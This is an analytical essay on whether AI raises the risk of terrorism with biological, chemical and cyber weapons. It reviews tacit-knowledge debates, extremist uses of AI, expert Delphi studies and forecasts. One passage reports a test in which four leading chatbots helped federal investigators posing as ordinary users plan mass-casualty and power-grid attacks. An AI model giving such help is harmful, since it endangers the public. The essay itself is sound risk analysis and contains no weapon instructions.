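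The experts agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected the largest gains to go to states and to people who have some scientific training but lack knowledge of weapons. Many of them said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. They also expected AI to help attackers plan an attack and spread false information during it, which could increase panic and interfere with the medical response.

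Bajema and Zarka criticise other researchers for concentrating on what AI makes possible and neglecting whether anyone wants to do it. Information about biological weapons has become easier to find over three decades, but few groups have gone beyond an interest in them. A group also weighs such weapons against guns and explosives, which are easier to get and control.

These conclusions are based on expert opinion because there are hardly any cases to study. Between 17 and 53 experts answered each core question, depending on the weapon. Most came from the United States or allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately chose people who advise governments. The experts answered before the models of 2026 appeared. Bajema and Zarka expect the need for human skill to fall if AI learns to control robots well or matches human knowledge in every field. General-purpose models can already control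 a simulated humanoid robot in simple tasks, but delicate laboratory work is much harder.

### Is practical skill a lasting barrier?

The sharpest disagreement is about tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. If a lack of it stopped Aum and delayed the factory in Kazakhstan, improving written advice may not help a beginner much.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge will remain a barrier because no one person holds all of it. A scientist may do something essential without noticing. A team knows things that none of its members knows alone, and that knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits can help people learn from each other or prevent them from doing so. Even perfect instructions don't give a beginner the skill to carry them out or adapt them to a different laboratory.

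The Islamic State's experience with car bombs supports this. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, report that the bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. In their view, people can succeed at difficult technical projects with knowledge that a language model can put into words. They questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They want developers to test whether a model can explain each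 of the elements a project needs to succeed. Writing with Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, they also said that the remaining barriers "are falling apart", in a passage quoted by Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*

Conversations with a model can't show that a beginner could follow its advice. In the eight-week laboratory trial, novices with newer models did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet. This is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, at least for beginners with a few weeks to learn. But wrong answers from the models caused some of the failures, so the trial doesn't fully support the historians either.

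The Soviet case is also an imperfect guide to AI. The factory's staff had written instructions, whereas a model can respond to a description or photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to change. That makes it more like a visiting colleague than a manual, although it can't take over the work. The Soviet military also needed a reliable weapon. A terrorist might accept a much worse one, but Aum would have done so too and still failed.

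Not all scholars accept the suggestion by Danzig's team that chemistry needs less tacit knowledge than biology. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites the view that all scientific work requires tacit knowledge, and an argument by the sociologist Harry Collins that even using a bread machine does. If Collins is right, the need for tacit knowledge is weak evidence that a task is hard, since most people learn to use a bread machine. It is more useful to ask how long a person needs to acquire the skill, and whether AI shortens that time.

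On the present evidence, the historians have the stronger case about lone beginners. It is weaker for trained people who lack one speciality.

### What extremists have done with AI

Extremists mostly use AI for propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor the Islamic State's online networks, first saw its supporters use AI-made images around 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Others objected that the technology came from unbelievers, and later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings.

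In June 2025, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch called using AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the claim. The magazine's practical advice was shallow, and included asking a chatbot to suggest ideas for a modest-fashion business. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and translate, but there is no good measure of whether it has brought the group more recruits.

Some extremists have also used AI to prepare attacks. The cases below come from *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense by security analyst Ryan Brobst, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which describes the Indian case. The Canadian attacker's motives are unclear, so that case may not involve extremism.

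| Case | Reported use of AI | Basis for the claim | Did AI make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bombing in Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT helped with an explosive device | Police statements | Doubtful, since the attacker was a special forces soldier |
| Bombing in Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT gave advice on an explosive device | Investigators' charge sheet, not yet a verdict | Unknown, since the accused also used YouTube |
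| School shooting in Canada, February 2026 | The attacker consulted ChatGPT beforehand | An allegation | Unknown |
| Boko Haram in Nigeria, reported July 2026 | Planning attacks, fixing weapons and designing explosives | Interviews with 27 former members | Unknown, since nobody compared attacks with and without AI |

The interviews with former Boko Haram members matter most because they describe an organised group using AI regularly. They also describe Islamic State members training some Boko Haram fighters in person to use it. But former members may exaggerate or misremember, and none of them described work on weapons of mass destruction.

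Safeguards don't reliably prevent this kind of help. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports a test in which four leading chatbots helped federal investigators who posed as ordinary users.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which AI helped an extremist make or use a chemical or biological weapon. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which describes several researchers who tried to use the company's models for biology that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity each time. It also says that harmful biological work is often hard to distinguish from beneficial work, so the cases don't establish that anyone wanted a weapon. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* nonetheless treats them as proof that people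 attempt dangerous things with AI.

The same report describes people in Yemen who used Claude Code to work on missiles, including one with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) attributes this work to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. Missiles can carry weapons of mass destruction but aren't themselves weapons of mass destruction, so the case doesn't support the article's headline. But it does suggest that some armed groups want AI for serious engineering.

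In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an Ohio man with possessing the poison ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had previously been convicted for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). Neither of the new charges concerns AI. Extremists in Britain and Germany had tried to make ricin long before chatbots existed, so another ricin case would not by itself show that AI had made a difference.

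### Why terrorists choose simple weapons

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. Terrorists have good reasons to prefer familiar weapons, because a new one that fails wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Familiar weapons can also kill more people. The 1995 bombing of a government building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, more than eight times as many as Aum's two sarin attacks combined.

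Brobst therefore thinks AI developers should worry more about conventional attacks. He compares the Oklahoma City bombing with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five, and attributes much of the difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so his comparison can't show how many more people an attacker with AI would kill. CSIS expects AI to have a smaller effect, making inexperienced attackers somewhat more competent, though many would still fail because of stress or poor organisation.

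People have also overestimated terrorists. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass deaths with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. The predictions were wrong. Such fears can themselves do harm, as when they helped the American and British governments make the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

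However, groups may have preferred simple weapons partly because the alternatives were difficult. If AI makes a biological weapon much easier to build, the record may no longer be a good guide to what they will choose. Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in which a group first uses a new technology badly, then improves its methods as commercial versions get better, and finally becomes much more effective. The Islamic State did this with drones. But if a drone crashed, it could buy another cheap one and try again, while a failed attempt at a biological weapon may waste months of work or kill the people making it.

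Easier access would also matter most for the few people and groups, such as Aum, who want far more deaths than a gun or bomb can cause. Most terrorists do not want this, so a forecast based on the average terrorist could be right about nearly all of them and still miss a group like Aum.

The historical record is too short to rule out a serious risk even without AI. No terrorist group is known to have killed a hundred people with a biological weapon in the past 30 years. But if such attacks happened at random, once every ten years on average, there would be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of a 30-year period without one. The short period since models became capable is even weaker evidence that AI has left the risk unchanged. If the true rate were one attack every 30 years and AI doubled it, the chance of two years without an attack would fall only from 94% to 88%.

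## Expert judgement and forecasts

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with help from AI, and the models that might help change every few months, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. Instead, they ask experts to estimate the probability from indirect evidence, such as test scores, laboratory trials and the history of failed plots.

In the simplest kind of study, a panel of experts answers once and the organisers report the average or median. A Delphi study has several rounds. After each one, the experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. They can disagree with prominent colleagues without doing so publicly, and those who misread a question can correct themselves. However, experts may also move their answers closer to the middle of the group's without having learned anything new.

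Forecasting gives each question a date and a rule for deciding who was right, so organisers can score people over many questions. Those who do best are called superforecasters. They usually know less about viruses than a virologist but have a record of accuracy on other subjects. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey, because they worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. Forecasters normally improve by arguing with each other, which is harder when a subject may be unsafe to discuss openly.

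### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The best-known estimate for biology comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Respondents gave separate estimates for scenarios in which AI had or had not reached certain abilities. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

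| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, a rise in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 14%.

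In the second and third rows, the experts gave a slightly lower number for a world in which half of non-experts can make a virus than for one in which a model passes a written test. The reverse would make more sense, because a model could pass the test without enabling a single beginner to make a virus. Small differences between the experts' answers probably mean little, and the safest reading is that they expected capable AI to make such an epidemic several times more likely.

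The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, assuming that governments required the best models to stay closed, developers made the models hard to trick, and large economies made DNA suppliers check customers and orders. The first assumption has failed, since anyone can download models only months behind the best closed ones. Governments can still require checks on DNA orders, which would presumably leave the risk between 0.4% and 1.25%.

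Most of the experts expected models to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The yearly risk may be below 1.5% even though the condition has come true. People who expected this result in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving alongside other advances, such as better laboratory robots. A model that passes the test early, without those advances, may be less dangerous than the one they had in mind. Specialists underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer questions, but they overestimated how much the answers would help beginners. In the eight-week laboratory trial, far fewer novices with AI finished than specialists had expected.

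### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts rated how much harm 24 risks might cause over the following five years. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts mostly rated risks in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

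| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With cost-effective measures | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | Over 5% | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and models that pursue goals nobody gave them. The weapons category combines hacking with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons and explosives, so the study can't show which of these worried the experts most. "False information" was among the five most severe risks, but that category covers mistakes that AI makes inadvertently, not propaganda.

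The experts disagreed most about the chance of a catastrophe. They tended to agree that the typical harm would be substantial, a level that includes up to 99 casualties or losses of up to $100 million. They also disagreed more about dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval for their average estimate runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. This range describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it could be narrow even if all of them were wrong.

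An expert could have been thinking mainly of financial losses, so the 21% figure is not necessarily the chance that AI will help somebody kill a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

A newer survey suggests that the Delphi figures are high. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts put the chance at 62% by 2050, but at no more than 25% by 2031, counting every cause from hacking to faulty power grids. The Delphi experts gave nearly a 25% chance to one category alone, with a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi study also counts gradual losses and damage to democracy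 that don't result from a single event, which may explain part of the gap, though I doubt it explains all of it.

### What official bodies conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't put probabilities on the three dangers. Bengio and colleagues treat cyberattacks as a present problem, because criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for them, but leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They report that developers added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. They also say it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold people back. They find that AI can persuade as well as human writers in experiments, and that its use for manipulation in the real world has been documented but is not widespread. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and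 the attacks with ARTEX, so the part on cyberattacks is the most outdated.

By June the tone was more urgent. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warn company leaders that advanced models will transform both attack and defence within months. The agencies recommend disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported equipment, limiting who has access, and rehearsing for a break-in. They admit that none of this advice is new.

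The heads of these agencies see secret intelligence that academics don't, which is a reason to take them seriously. But their three-page statement contains no cases or figures, and they have reasons to warn early, since an agency gets more blame for staying silent before a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. Google's report of a fully automated attack five months later fits the warning, although "transform" is too vague for any single attack to prove it right. The advice is worth following even for a reader who thinks the agencies exaggerate, because it takes little effort and would help if they are right.

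*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published on 17 November, deals most directly with wider access. It examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, and why policy hasn't kept up. The concern about policy is well founded, because the American review framework doesn't cover open-weight models. But groups linked to states also use these tools, as in the ARTEX attacks and the campaign against Takaichi, so a policy aimed only at non-state groups would miss some of the most serious users.

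### Predictions that could turn out wrong

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI, because general warnings are hard to check afterwards. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it.

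Casper explained some of the reasoning in an interview reported in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects such an attack to be biological, chemical or digital, and to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

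The prediction about the model matters for policy but could be hard to disprove. It would be wrong if an attack used a well-protected closed model, but many people would then conclude that the protection must have been poor. A fair test needs a definition of "poor" beforehand, such as falling below a minimum score on an independent test of safeguards. Investigators would also have to identify the model, which they have done in fewer than half of the known AI hacking cases.

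The prediction about the type of attack has a different problem because the paper covers only cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. A bomb built with ChatGPT's help that killed 60 people would not count against the prediction. This is a large omission, since terrorists mostly use guns and bombs. Juelich (2026), a co-author of the paper, describes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* how Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and everyday operations. If the predictions covered every kind of terrorism, a conventional attack might well be the first to refute them.

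### How far to trust the estimates

The studies agree partly because they draw on the same people and evidence. Casper is also listed as an author of the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors took part in it as experts. Saeri and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which relies heavily on tests by developers and government institutes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI greatly helps science graduates. That is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's result, but the model also uses expert estimates as inputs, so it is only partly independent.

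People who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues contacted 826 people through their database and referrals, and 20% completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. This can't be the whole story, though. Superforecasters agreed with the experts about epidemics, and gave a higher chance than they did, 70% against 62%, of a major AI harm event by 2050. (The general public said 35%.)

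Vague questions add more noise. The Delphi survey described its safer scenario only as one in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so one expert may have imagined voluntary promises and another strict laws. A precisely worded question can still leave out relevant events. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, although a reader who wanted to know whether governments would step in might reasonably think it should.

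The choice of threshold can also determine whether an attack counts as major. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer than 50 people but injured a great many. A similar attack carried out with AI's help could count as major under the Belfer Center's threshold but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

The main problem is that almost none of the important forecasts can be checked yet, and waiting won't help much. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate. Organisers can score experts on easier questions, such as when a model will pass a test, but the known results are poor, and skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting terrorism.

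Some sceptics think that forecasting these risks is itself misleading. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticise policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more convincing but makes the exact events less probable. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and reflect worst cases. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, writes that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI.

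These are good reasons to distrust a precise number, but ignoring rare disasters amounts to forecasting that their chance is near zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the more useful criticism that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a government judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. By this standard, the epidemic study is more valuable than the Delphi ranking because it estimated the effect of specific safeguards. Its estimate that they would cancel most of the added risk may be wrong, but a government can act on it and argue with it.

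### Why experts and the record disagree

The experts place weapons of mass destruction alongside cyberattacks at the top, and nearly as many of them name political influence among their main concerns. This ranking does not match the order by number of reported cases. Cyberattacks are far ahead, with hundreds of reports and many confirmed victims. Influence operations come second, though few had a large audience. Weapons of mass destruction come last, with no publicly confirmed attack that AI made possible.

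Weapons of mass destruction rank high largely because of their potential severity. Suppose AI contributes to 200 cyberattacks a year that cost $5 million each, and adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The attacks cost $1 billion a year. If a government values preventing one death at $5 million, the epidemic's 1,200 expected deaths a year are equivalent to $6 billion, even though in almost every year nobody dies. If AI added only 0.2 points, however, the two harms would be equal, and nobody can tell from past attacks whether 0.2 or 1.2 is closer to the truth.

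The 2026 survey supports this explanation. When the Forecasting Research Institute lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion, forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. With the lower threshold for deaths, their ranking looks more like the record.

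The same experts expect hacking and fraud to get much worse. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. Many respondents thought deception would drive the increase, so much of it would be fraud rather than attacks on computers.

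Severity explains less of the experts' concern about influence. Saeri and colleagues count the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, so propaganda could reach the top of their severity scale without causing any deaths. Influence wasn't among the five most severe risks in their study, but it still ranked third among the experts' concerns. When choosing their main concerns, the experts could pick from all 24 risks, including ones outside their field. Saeri and colleagues suggest that familiar or prominent risks may have come to mind more easily. That could have favoured influence, since far more people have seen a fake video than a weapons laboratory. The experts may also be right about damage that view counts don't capture, such as a slow loss of trust. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to build up gradually, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A gradual effect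 would be easy to overlook in a list of separate incidents.
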